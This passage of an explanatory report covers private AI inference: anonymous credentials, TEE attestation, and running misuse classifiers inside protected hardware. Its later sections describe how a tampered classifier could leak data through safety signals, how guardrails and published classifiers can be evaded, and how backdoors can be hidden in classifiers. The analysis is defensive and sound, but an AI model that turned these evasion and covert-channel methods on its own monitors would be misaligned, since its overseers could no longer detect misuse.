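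To see how this works with the numbers from the Schnorr proof, suppose the secret 7 identifies the user, and the issuer builds the random number 4 into the coin in hidden form, so the user has to use it every time. When the user first spends the coin, the challenge is 3 and the answer is 3. If the user spends it again and the challenge is 5, the answer is 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. The two answers differ by 3 and the two challenges by 2, and dividing 3 by 2 modulo 11 gives 7, the user's identity. A user who spends each coin only once reveals nothing about their identity, and nobody has to be trusted with the power to unmask users.

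This works only for offences that a mathematical check can detect, such as spending twice. Identifying a user who plans a ransomware attack requires an opener, a party with the power to reveal identities. The user encrypts their identity with the opener's public key and proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted identity matches the one in their credential. The provider stores the encrypted identity but can't read it. If the provider later finds evidence of an attack, it asks the opener to decrypt the identity. To prevent abuse, designers can split the opener's key so that, for example, any three of five organisations must cooperate to use it.

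The best argument for an opener is that the police may need a user's identity in an emergency. If a user describes plans for a shooting, a provider with only a pseudonym can close the account but can't tell the police whom to look for. A ban alone might also push the person to another service without anyone being warned.

One serious objection, however, is that the opener's key would be an attractive target for thieves, because whoever holds it can identify every user whose encrypted identity the provider has kept, including users from years ago. Splitting the key protects against thieves much better than against a government that can order all five holders to cooperate. Another serious objection is that the cryptography limits who can open an identity but not why, so a system built to identify people planning shootings could later be used for copyright lawsuits or immigration enforcement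 without any change to the code.

Mistakes would also be hard to undo, because a provider that had wrongly learned someone's name couldn't unlearn it, and the hospital's security team would regularly trigger the same alerts as an attacker. Recording each opening in a transparency log would at least expose heavy use, but a user can't check for openings that bypass the log. Subverted software could hide a tracing mark in tokens that look normal even to an auditor with every private key. Finally, unmasking identifies whoever passed the identity check, so if the impostor had bought the credential, it would lead the police to the seller.

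Business customers may not need an outside opener. The hospital already knows its doctors, so it could issue the credentials itself and keep the list of who holds which pseudonym. *PseudoID*, an old login system that Dey and Weis built with blind signatures, showed that such tokens can work with an existing standard for signing in to websites. The provider would know that a request came from one of the hospital's staff, and if it saw something alarming, it could send the pseudonym to the hospital, which would look up the name. Like alerts that go only to the customer, this works against a thief using a doctor's login but not against an impostor posing as the hospital, who would hold the list.

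## How attestation and confidential inference keep prompts from the provider

Private inference hides the content of a prompt, whereas anonymous credentials hide who sent it. Engineers often call private inference "confidential inference" when the model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Under zero data retention (ZDR), the hospital has to trust OpenAI's promise that its staff cannot review prompts. With confidential inference, the hospital's software can check part of that promise before it sends anything.

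*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, starts from the premise that a model can only work on decrypted text. The designer has to ensure that decryption happens only where the machine's operator cannot see the text, and give the customer evidence of this.

The paper describes three parties who may distrust one another: the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that runs the machines. If the hospital uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic owns the model, the hospital owns the data and Amazon runs the machines. Anthropic wants to keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from Amazon, while the hospital wants to keep its letters from both companies. If a provider runs its own model on its own machines, the hospital needs to protect its letters from only one company, but that company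 controls everything except the chip.

### Shielding the memory

Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks for a summary of a discharge letter. Before the request arrives, the provider has started a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor divides the server among the virtual machines and can normally read all their memory.

Recent server processors with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX can keep administrators from reading a virtual machine's memory. The processor creates an encryption key for each protected virtual machine and keeps it inaccessible to all software. It encrypts data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, for that virtual machine only, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The processor also stops the hypervisor from altering the protected memory or replacing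 it with an older copy, and it turns off debugging tools that could expose the program's work.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that hardware has to wall off the memory, because a program doing so would run on an operating system the provider controls, and the provider could load another program to get around it. The provider still controls the power, the network and the timing, so it can switch the machine off or refuse to deliver messages.

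Designers also have to choose how much software to put inside the protected environment. Protecting a whole virtual machine lets existing software run with few changes, but it also brings in the operating system and its bugs. A smaller design contains only the program that runs the model, with a single channel to the outside.

### Measuring the start

A shielded machine running the wrong software is no use to the hospital, so the machine records what it loads. The processor measures the first piece of software, and each piece then measures the next before starting it. The results go into a register that software can add to but cannot reset while the machine is running. The rule is

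new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component).

As an example with small numbers, suppose the register starts at 0. For each component, the machine multiplies the register by 31, adds the component's fingerprint and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1009. The fingerprints are 412 for the firmware, 87 for the operating system and 655 for the program that runs the model.

1. The firmware takes the register from 0 to 412.
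2. The operating system gives 31 × 412 + 87 = 12,859, which leaves 751.
3. The model program gives 31 × 751 + 655 = 23,936, which leaves 729.

The final measurement is 729. If the provider altered the operating system so that its fingerprint became 88, the register would end at 760. The altered system could not hide the change, because its fingerprint went into the register before the system started.

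In this toy version, a cheater could also load a model program with the fingerprint 624, which would bring the register back to 729. Real machines use cryptographic hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a combination for them.

### The signed report

The hospital now needs to know that the measurement came from a real chip. Remote attestation settles this in one exchange.

1. The hospital's software picks a large random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
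2. Software inside the TEE creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that key stays in protected memory. The software hashes the public key together with the nonce and gives the hash to the processor.
3. The processor writes a report that contains the measurement, its own firmware version, whether debugging is on, and the hash. It signs the report with a key that belongs to that chip alone.
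4. The server sends the hospital the report, the public key and the chip's certificates.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature, recomputes the hash, and compares the measurement with the values it accepts.

A certificate is a signed statement about who holds a key. On AMD's server chips, AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the key in the individual chip. The hospital's software needs only the root key in advance to verify each certificate. A program imitating a TEE could report any measurement, including 729, but its author could not get AMD to certify its signing key.

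The nonce prevents replay, in which a provider saves a good report and presents it again after changing the software. The hash of the public key in the report prevents another attack, in which a dishonest server forwards the hospital's challenge to an honest machine and returns that machine's genuine report with the dishonest server's own public key. The dishonest server could then read everything the hospital encrypted with that key. The substitution shows up in step 5 because the hash in the report is of the honest machine's key.

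jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe a small working example. Their company makes a journaling app that normally runs a model on the user's computer, and sends work to protected machines in Microsoft's cloud when the computer is too weak. The app verifies AMD's signature, a fresh signed statement of what the machine loaded at startup, and separate evidence from the graphics processor (GPU). It also reads the firmware level from the chip's certificate and refuses anything below a minimum, since a genuine chip with old firmware may have known holes. If any check fails, the app sends nothing and does not fall back to another service.

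The app's open-source code includes the values it accepts, so the company cannot change them without issuing a new release that anyone can see. This suits a cautious customer, but the company has to update every user's app whenever it fixes a bug on the server.

Customers can also skip the most important part of the check, which is confirming which program is running. Phala, a company that sells access to protected machines, says in *Private Inference* that the customer's software runs the check locally with a fresh nonce. The check confirms that the measured release is an accepted one only "when the caller pins accepted compose hashes", meaning that the customer has listed the measurements it will accept. Without such a list, the customer learns only that some program is running on genuine Intel hardware.

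### Releasing the keys

The hospital's software now encrypts the letter so that only the attested machine can read it. In practice, it uses the machine's public key to set up a one-off session key, which encrypts both the letter and the reply.

This encryption keeps prompts from the operator only if it ends inside the TEE. Web services commonly decrypt traffic at a load balancer, a machine that shares work among the servers behind it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if the service decrypts a prompt there and then passes it to the TEE, the operator has already had access to the text. An operator could therefore truthfully advertise that its model runs in a TEE and still read every prompt.

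The model's owner also needs evidence about the TEE before the model's weights are loaded into it. The weights are kept encrypted in ordinary storage, and a key management system holds the key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE sends this system an attestation report containing a public key. The system checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back, so only the attested program can unlock the model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) applies the same method, but the protected program also verifies the party that sends it the key.

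Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the weak point is the rule that decides who may have the key. If the key management system runs in the model owner's cloud account, an attacker who takes over that account can edit the rule and release the key to any program. The owner could run the system on its own hardware, but would have to build it securely and validate the attestation reports correctly. The system could also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it, but some current TEEs have no persistent storage for the key.

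A hospital could protect its letters the same way, by storing them encrypted under a rule that releases the key only to the approved program. But then whoever can edit the rule can read the letters. If the hospital instead encrypts each letter directly to the key in a fresh attestation report, it has to trust fewer people.

### To the GPU and back

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the prompt has to cross a connection that the operator could tap. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, supports confidential computing and has its own signing key, with certificates leading back to NVIDIA. The software in the trusted execution environment (TEE) checks the GPU's report before sending the GPU any data, and the two devices then agree on a key for the connection.

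The H100 GPU cannot read the processor's protected memory directly, so the processor encrypts the text and places it in ordinary memory. The GPU then fetches the text and decrypts it internally. The H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted and relies on blocking outside access and on the difficulty of physically tapping memory built into the same package as the chip.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe two alternatives. In one, the key exists only inside the GPU, and the main processor passes along data it cannot read, so the processor does not need a TEE. In the other, the GPU has no protection of its own, and the server lets only the TEE use it. This works with older or simpler hardware, but data travels unencrypted between the TEE and the GPU, and they warn that some attacks remain possible.

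The paper covers a single GPU and leaves out the connections between GPUs. The largest models are too big for one GPU, so those connections also carry the prompt, in the form of intermediate results. NVIDIA extended its encryption to these connections with Blackwell, the generation after the H100's.

The GPU produces the summary piece by piece and returns it over the same protected connection. The software in the TEE encrypts it with the session key. The server's ordinary software, which cannot read the encrypted summary, forwards it to the doctor's computer, which decrypts it. A well-designed program then discards the session key and everything it held in memory.

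Prompt caching and web search make it harder to keep prompts private. Providers often store a processed form of recent prompts so they don't have to process the same text again when a customer resends it, and that cache needs the same protection as the prompts. A model that searches the web sends its search terms outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), and a search for a rare disease and a small town can reveal a good deal about a patient.

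### What a valid report proves

When every check passes, the hospital knows that a genuine chip, with a stated firmware version, loaded software with a particular measurement into protected memory. It also knows that the machine holds the private key for the conversation and that the report is recent. The checks don't establish that the software is harmless. A program that copied every letter to a public website would pass them too if the hospital had accepted its measurement.

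The measurement also covers what the machine loaded, so it gives little information about what has happened since. If an attacker takes over a running program through a bug, the measurement stays the same.

The attestation report also does not show that the provider uses only this machine. The provider may run an unprotected copy of the service for customers who never check, and an attested program could send its text to another server if its code allowed that. The hospital has evidence only about the machine whose key it used, so the check has to happen for every connection, in software that the provider cannot change without being noticed. A web page is a poor place for the check because the provider could send one doctor a version that skips it.

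The measurement may not cover the model itself either. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected program is a general-purpose loader that can run many models and receives the weights later. A hospital that wants proof of which model wrote its summary needs a program that also checks the weights against an expected hash, and the program's measurement must include that hash. Otherwise a dishonest reseller could run a cheap model inside a genuine TEE.

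### Making the measurement mean something

A measurement is a long string of digits, so someone has to connect it to software that a person can read. The usual way is to publish the source code and let others rebuild the program from it. If the rebuilt program's measurement matches the one in the attestation report, the provider's machine is running that code.

This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often aren't, for example because a tool stamps the current time into the file or packs its parts in whatever order the disk returned them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a build usually has several steps, such as compiling the code, packing it into an image and preparing the image for the TEE, and every step has to be reproducible. Where that isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools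 to compare the finished file with the source, which takes more work and leaves more room for error.

The paper allows for source code that only the model's owner and the machine operator can see. That suits those two companies, but the code must be open for the hospital, or someone it trusts, to check for a line that copies letters elsewhere.

Reproducible builds can't reveal a compromised compiler if everyone uses it, because everyone then gets the same compromised program and the measurements match. The paper describes a 2016 conference talk that showed build tools for Intel's TEEs being downloaded over an unencrypted connection, which would have let an attacker on the network insert malware into them. The paper recommends using as few outside components as possible.

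Even with perfect builds, a provider could publish a clean version for researchers and give the hospital a list of accepted versions that also includes one nobody has examined. A transparency log guards against this if the customer's software refuses any machine whose measurement isn't in the log.

A customer can check an entry without downloading the whole log. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. To show that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the customer's software recomputes the root. A log with a million entries has about 20 levels, so the proof is 20 hashes, well under a kilobyte. Any change to an old entry would change the root.

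A dishonest operator might still show the hospital one log and the researchers another. Customers and outside observers therefore need to compare roots, and it helps if a company other than the provider runs the log. A provider can still run bad software, but the log ensures a permanent record of it, which deters the provider only if somebody examines the entries.

### The designs compared

In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. A device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements appear in Apple's transparency log, and it collects their attestations in advance to save time. A system that doesn't know who the user is chooses a few servers for each request, and the device encrypts only to those. An attacker who compromised one server would therefore see only a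 small share of requests and could not easily steer a chosen victim's requests to it.

Apple publishes the software image of every production build, tools for running it on a Mac, and the source code of some components. Researchers can therefore examine what is running, although reading a compiled program is much slower than reading source. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging it, so a bad version could run for weeks before outsiders could inspect it. Apple also makes the chip, the server software and the phone that does the checking, and no independent manufacturer signs the attestation report.

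Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, handles AI tasks such as summarising unread WhatsApp messages. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so companies other than Meta vouch for the hardware. WhatsApp checks the measurement of the server's software against a third-party ledger, and Meta announced that researchers would get the software images. The user still relies on Meta for the app that performs the check.

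Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs its Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for features on Pixel phones. Before connecting, the phone checks the servers' attestation to confirm that the measurement is on Google's list, but only Google knows what the listed software does. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on running language models in TEEs that anyone can buy or rent, says the system's guarantees are difficult to verify because the code is closed and Google offers no binary to inspect.

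Confident Security, a startup, says it created an open-source standard called OpenPCC, based on Apple's system, that combines attestation with the relays and blind signatures used in anonymous credentials. This open alternative gives customers the most to check, because the code is public and the hardware comes from companies that don't run the service. It suits models whose weights are available to download, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to choose to offer their models this way. The startup's claim that OpenPCC "provably guarantees that nobody can see the user's prompt" goes too far, because a valid attestation report leaves much unproved. *OpenPcc* also criticises the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic for giving a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. The criticism is fair, although that paper presents itself as a set of design principles.

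OpenAI first showed Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, about two months before the pilot. According to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news service, OpenAI's product page describes confidential computing combined with strict, verifiable controls. Faisal quotes OpenAI's phrase "attested confidential environments" and reports that the product page lists an API preview. Both descriptions fit the scheme described above.

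IT之家, another Chinese technology site, reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works or which customers were testing it. It is therefore unclear whose hardware signs the reports, whether the measurements go into a public log, and whether customers can read the code. Test customers may know more, but no one else can yet carry out the promised verification.

| Design | Status, December 2026 | Who signs for the hardware | Who can check the software |
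|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Published design | Depends on the chips used | Customers, if the code is open; otherwise only the model's owner and the operator |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use | Apple | The device checks the log; researchers can inspect every published build |
| Meta Private Processing | In use | AMD and NVIDIA | WhatsApp checks a third party's ledger; Meta promised researchers the images |
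| Google Private AI Compute | In use | Google and AMD | The phone checks attestation; outsiders had no binary to inspect, according to *OpenPcc* |
| *OpenPcc* | Research design | Makers of commercial TEEs | Anyone able to read and rebuild open code |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Limited testing | Not public | Not public |

Users of even the best of these services still have to trust other parties. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and abuse monitoring systems among them, and concludes that such services don't match the guarantees of end-to-end encryption. In an encrypted messaging app, only the people talking hold the keys, whereas a hospital using confidential inference sends its letter to someone else's computer and relies on AMD, Intel or NVIDIA to have built hardware that keeps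 the computer's owner from reading the letter.

### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode slows inference on a single GPU only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) compares the speed of open models with 8, 14 and 70 billion parameters on the H100 and its successor, the H200, with and without confidential mode. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest model and for long texts. Some of the researchers worked for Phala, which sells confidential computing services.

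Chrapek and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Throughput on the H100 fell by 4–8%, and the loss shrank as the inputs grew and as the GPU handled more requests at once. They also ran versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel processors without a GPU, where the TEE reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased response time by up to 20%.

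The GPU computes at full speed on decrypted data, and the extra work happens at its connection to the processor. NVIDIA put the encrypted transfer rate between processor and H100 at about 4 gigabytes a second, far below the normal rate. A doctor sending a letter of a few kilobytes wouldn't notice the delay. Loading the model's weights takes longer. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes and takes about four seconds to transfer, but the server does this once and then answers many requests.

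These tests are less informative about the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so each request is spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange data. NVIDIA claims Blackwell runs at nearly the same speed with protection on, but a manufacturer's claim is weak evidence. The supply of suitable machines may be a tighter limit than speed for now. According to IT之家, the OpenAI employee leading the project said the company was acquiring confidential computing capacity to expand.

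### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, so the provider could run the model without decrypting the prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for large-scale AI.

Encrypted text generation has become faster since, but it is still much slower than confidential computing. *Cachemir* (2026) reports just under 100 seconds on a GPU for each token, or word fragment, from a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token summary would take about eight hours. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an H100 in confidential mode ran a model of the same size roughly 10,000 times faster, at more than 100 tokens a second. The leading models are many times larger.

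Other methods split the computation among several parties so that none of them sees the whole input. *OpenPcc* mentions a recent example, SPRINT, which requires its operators to retrain the model first. These methods may eventually suit small models and short, very sensitive questions. A hospital that wants its letters today has to trust either the provider's staff or a chip maker.

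## Checking for misuse inside the protected environment

Confidential inference hides both the hospital's letters and the impostor's attack plans from the provider's staff. The usual proposal is to run the misuse classifier inside the same attested environment as the model. The classifier reads the prompt and the answer, the program around it blocks or allows the exchange, and the provider receives a safety signal without seeing the text.

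### From the prompt to the signal

Suppose the impostor gets impatient and asks outright for a program that locks a hospital's files and deletes the backups.

1. The impostor's software checks the attestation report and sends the encrypted request, just as the hospital's would. The measurement covers the classifier as well as the program that runs the model.
2. The program inside the TEE decrypts the prompt and passes it to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each prohibited category. Here it gives 0.96 for cyberattacks and almost nothing for the rest.
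3. The program compares the scores with a blocking threshold, say 0.9. This request exceeds it, so the program returns a refusal and the model never receives the prompt.
4. If a prompt passes, the classifier also reads the model's answer, since a vague question can produce a dangerous answer. The program can hold the text back until the classifier has finished, which makes the user wait. It can also release the text as the model writes and stop partway, which lets some of it out.
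5. The program converts the scores into a safety signal using a fixed table. For the impostor, this might be "cyberattack, severity 4", sent with the account number.
6. The program deletes the text, unless the customer has arranged to store it under its own keys.

The privacy of this design depends on step 5 being the only way out. The code that sends signals should therefore be a small, separate piece that rejects any classifier output not on the list. A reviewer can read a few hundred lines of such code and be fairly sure what they do, which isn't possible with a classifier's millions of parameters.

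OpenAI calls its version of the check Private Safety Processing and began rolling it out in September 2026, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*. Little is public about how it works. The Indian Express reported in August, in *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false alarms.

Anthropic's September announcement described alerts that went to the customer. In November, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic would also get an alert, without access to the related data. Anthropic would therefore be alerted even if the customer were an impostor.

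### Who needs the proof

The hospital wants proof that nothing except the signal leaves the TEE. The provider wrote the check and usually runs the machines, so it needs proof that the check is there only if another company, such as Amazon, operates the hardware. A regulator would want to know that every request went through the check.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, Gloria Z (2026) proposes that regulators use attestation, as customers already do. An auditor would request attestation reports from a company's machines and confirm, without seeing any prompts, that the approved software sends all inputs through safety classifiers. Flagged text would go to another private system, which would decide how to handle it under its own privacy rules.

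The essay also identifies the main problem with this plan, which is that an attestation report covers only one machine. The operator could run another on the same hardware without the check. The hospital cares only about the machine holding its letters, but a regulator would need some way to account for all of the company's computing power.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a working system that Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built for a related problem. A developer can put an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, on a messaging service such as Telegram and claim that it runs behind a safety check, or guardrail. Users cannot tell whether this is true, and the developer may want to keep the agent's instructions from them as a trade secret.

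In one design, a wrapper program containing an open-source guardrail starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The developer then loads the private agent, so the measurement does not cover it. Every message to or from the agent passes through the wrapper. For each answer, the TEE signs a report containing the measurement and a single hash of the question and answer. The user recomputes both values. If the developer had altered the guardrail, the measurement would not match, and if the developer had altered the answer, the hash would not match.

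The researchers tried both kinds of tampering and also corrupted the signed reports, and the verification caught every attempt. The method was designed to catch these changes, so the tests confirm that the code works but provide little evidence of how it would perform against a skilled attacker.

| Cost | Inside the TEE | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Running a content safety classifier | 547 ms | 421 ms |
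| Generating the answer in the same test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms |
| Creating the signed report | 98 ms | Not needed |
| Renting the machine | $0.192 an hour | $0.0104 an hour |

In the tests, the TEE made each step take 25–38% longer. Response times varied so much from run to run that the exact percentages are unreliable, but a person chatting with a bot would probably tolerate the delay. The rent was 18.5 times higher because the TEE has to keep its whole operating environment in memory, which requires a larger machine. A provider that already runs a large model in a TEE has such a machine, so its extra cost would be much smaller.

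The classifier itself also takes time. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, put the delay from classifiers that run on GPUs at tens to hundreds of milliseconds per request. They tested lighter classifiers that run on CPUs, and a pipeline that applies simple text patterns, then a CPU classifier, then a GPU classifier. This pipeline would suit private inference, because GPUs that support confidential computing are scarce and each request settled in the first two stages leaves more GPU capacity for the model.

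Proof-of-Guardrail would not keep the hospital's letters private, because its design assumes that the developer may see the questions and answers. In the experiments, the agent's model and the content safety classifier also ran on outside servers, which the TEE contacted over the internet. A private version would need to run both inside protected hardware.

Jin and colleagues also warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety. The classifier they used, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe texts in a public test set, and 41% of the texts it flagged as unsafe were safe. A malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and craft answers that get past it. A bug in the wrapper could also let the unmeasured agent run commands that switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers load written instructions but no executable code.

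### How much a signal can reveal

If a safety signal has 8 possible categories and 4 levels of severity, there are 8 × 4 = 32 possible signals. Since 32 is 2^5, each signal carries at most 5 bits of information. A thousand signals carry at most 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes. In plain text, that is 625 characters, about 100 words.

A fixed format limits leaks but does not prevent them. Someone at the provider could tamper with the classifier so that it uses signals as a code. The 32 signals are enough for the alphabet and six punctuation marks, so "cyberattack, severity 1" could mean A and "cyberattack, severity 2" could mean B. A patient's 12-letter name would take 12 signals, which would look like a small burst of ordinary alerts.

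The 5,000 bits also count only the signals' contents. If the hospital sends 10,000 requests and the classifier raises 1,000 signals, the choice of which requests to flag can carry about 4,700 more bits, nearly doubling the total to about 1.2 kilobytes.

A provider can reduce the leak by collecting less detail. Instead of sending each signal as it occurs, the program could send a daily tally of how many times each of the 32 signals came up, without their order or timing. There are far fewer possible tallies of 1,000 alerts than possible sequences, so the tally can carry only about 200 bits, or 25 bytes. But the provider might then learn of an attack a day late and could not tell which request had caused the alert.

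However, the number of bits is a poor measure of the harm. If the classifier looks for HIV, one bit per letter is enough to tell the provider which patients have it. The format cannot prevent this, so private inference also needs limits on what a classifier may look for.

OpenAI's ZDR exception for suspected child sexual abuse images doesn't fit the format, because a one-megabyte image holds 1,600 times as much data as a thousand signals. If a provider carried this exception over to private inference, it would need a separate channel for sending images out of the TEE, and the hospital would need some assurance that its scans and photographs could not leave the same way.

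### False alarms among ten million requests

Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. This produces 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1% of the alerts are correct. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a fairly accurate classifier produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

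AI companies rarely publish false-alarm rates for live traffic. The best figures come from two Anthropic papers on classifiers that mainly guard against questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor. The table applies these rates to the example and assumes 95% detection throughout.

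| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (Anthropic, 2025) | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.1% (the example) | 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 0.05% (Anthropic, 2026) | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

The comparison is rough because the papers counted refusals, a few of which may have been justified, and a company may set different thresholds for refusing a request and for reporting one. Cyberattacks are probably harder to classify than weapons, because a hospital's security team asks the impostor's questions every week, while hospital staff rarely ask how to make nerve gas. Even after Anthropic's roughly sevenfold improvement in a year, about 98% of the alerts in this example would be wrong. Weaker classifiers do far worse. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 11% of the safe texts in the tests by Jin and colleagues, which would mean 1.1 million false alerts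 a day.

Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images cut the number of images needing review by 48% while catching about as many abusive ones. The same gain in the example, which involves a different task, would raise the share of correct alerts from 0.9% to 1.8%. The classifier results come from OpenAI's own early tests, and the company gave no absolute false-alarm rate.

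Human reviewers check alerts for child abuse images and can handle many false alarms. At two minutes each, the 10,095 alerts in the example would take about 340 hours to review, or one eight-hour day for 42 people. A large provider could employ that many reviewers and identify the 95 real alerts the same day.

With private inference, nobody at the provider can read the text to tell the 95 true alerts from the 10,000 false ones. If the provider closed accounts automatically, more than 99% of the alerts it acted on would concern harmless requests. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. If a stricter setting reduced false alarms a hundredfold but detected only 40% of harmful requests, the provider would get 40 true alerts and 100 false ones, and would miss the other 60 harmful requests.

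Wrongly blocking a request does much less harm than wrongly closing an account. A doctor whose request is blocked can reword it or write the summary by hand, but if the provider closes the hospital's account, every doctor loses the tool. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is therefore reasonable for blocking individual answers, but a single alert at that rate is far too weak a reason to close an account.

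A second private check, like the one Gloria Z proposes, would help more. Suppose a larger and slower model rereads the 10,095 flagged requests inside a TEE, again catching 95% of the harmful ones but wrongly confirming 1% of the rest. About 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both would probably misjudge the same requests from the hospital's security team.

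The customer can also review alerts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a hospital that sends 5,000 requests a day would get about five false alerts a day, and its staff are already allowed to read the letters behind them. Help Net Security noted that under Anthropic's system the customer has to provide the staff to review alerts. This is easy for a big bank, but a small clinic may not have anyone to spare. Customer review would not catch the impostor, who would mark every alert as a mistake.

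An appeal can undo the provider's decision, but it reduces the customer's privacy. OpenAI lets customers share relevant content to contest an alert or clarify what they were doing. The hospital might therefore have to show OpenAI a patient's letter to get its account back, even though it bought the service to keep OpenAI from seeing such letters.

### Who may inspect the classifier

Customers want to know what the classifier flags before they trust it with patients' letters. The provider wants to keep that secret, because an attacker with a copy of the classifier could test thousands of wordings on a private computer and send only one that it misses. The failed attempts would never reach the provider, so they would raise no alerts.

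The simplest answer is to publish the classifier, as Proof-of-Guardrail does. Customers, researchers and journalists can then look for bias or hidden purposes, and anyone can rebuild the software and compare measurements. But attackers can also use the published classifier to practise evading it. Publication works best for narrow checks that are hard to evade even when public, such as a limit on the number of requests per hour. It works badly for a classifier that must recognise disguised requests for malware.

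Alternatively, a trusted auditor can examine the classifier and keep the details confidential. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for language models without the auditor and the provider having to trust each other. The provider's secret classifier could be audited in the same way.

1. The provider loads its encrypted classifier into a TEE, and the auditor loads an encrypted set of test prompts. The auditor does not see the classifier, and the provider cannot see the tests and train the classifier to pass them.
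2. The test program runs in a sealed-off part of the TEE and produces one overall result, such as "flagged 0.08% of 50,000 harmless medical letters".
3. The TEE signs a report that ties this result to the hash of the classifier and the hash of the tests, and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. When the hospital connects, the TEE that will handle its prompts checks that the classifier it has loaded has the hash in the log, and stops if it doesn't.

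In a trial with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the protected machine produced about 2 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The prototype used processors without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Either overhead is tolerable for an audit, which runs once per version of the classifier, not once per prompt. The researchers also point out that a single broken TEE could leak the secrets of both sides.

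This kind of audit can miss behavior that its tests don't cover. For example, a classifier that raised an alert whenever a letter named one particular politician would pass any test that left out the name. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a trigger that no practical amount of testing will find. An auditor who can also read the training data and question the engineers is therefore more useful than one who can only run tests.

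A hash commitment reveals less than an audit. The provider publishes a hash of the classifier, which fixes the classifier's contents without revealing what it looks for. Customers can verify that the classifier hasn't changed and that they all get the same one, so the provider can't secretly give a single hospital a different version.

The provider can make the hash more useful by promising to publish each classifier a year after retiring it, so that anyone can compare it with the old hash. Fear of exposure would discourage abuse, though attackers could study the old version for clues to the new one. The provider should also hash a long random number along with the classifier. Without that number, an attacker who suspected that a check used a short list of banned words could hash likely lists until one matched.

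| Method | What customers can learn | What attackers can learn | What customers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everything | Everything | Their own or others' reading of it |
| Trusted auditor | Test results and the auditor's opinion | Very little | The auditor, and the choice of tests |
| Hash commitment | That everyone has the same, unchanged classifier | Almost nothing | The provider, until it publishes the classifier |

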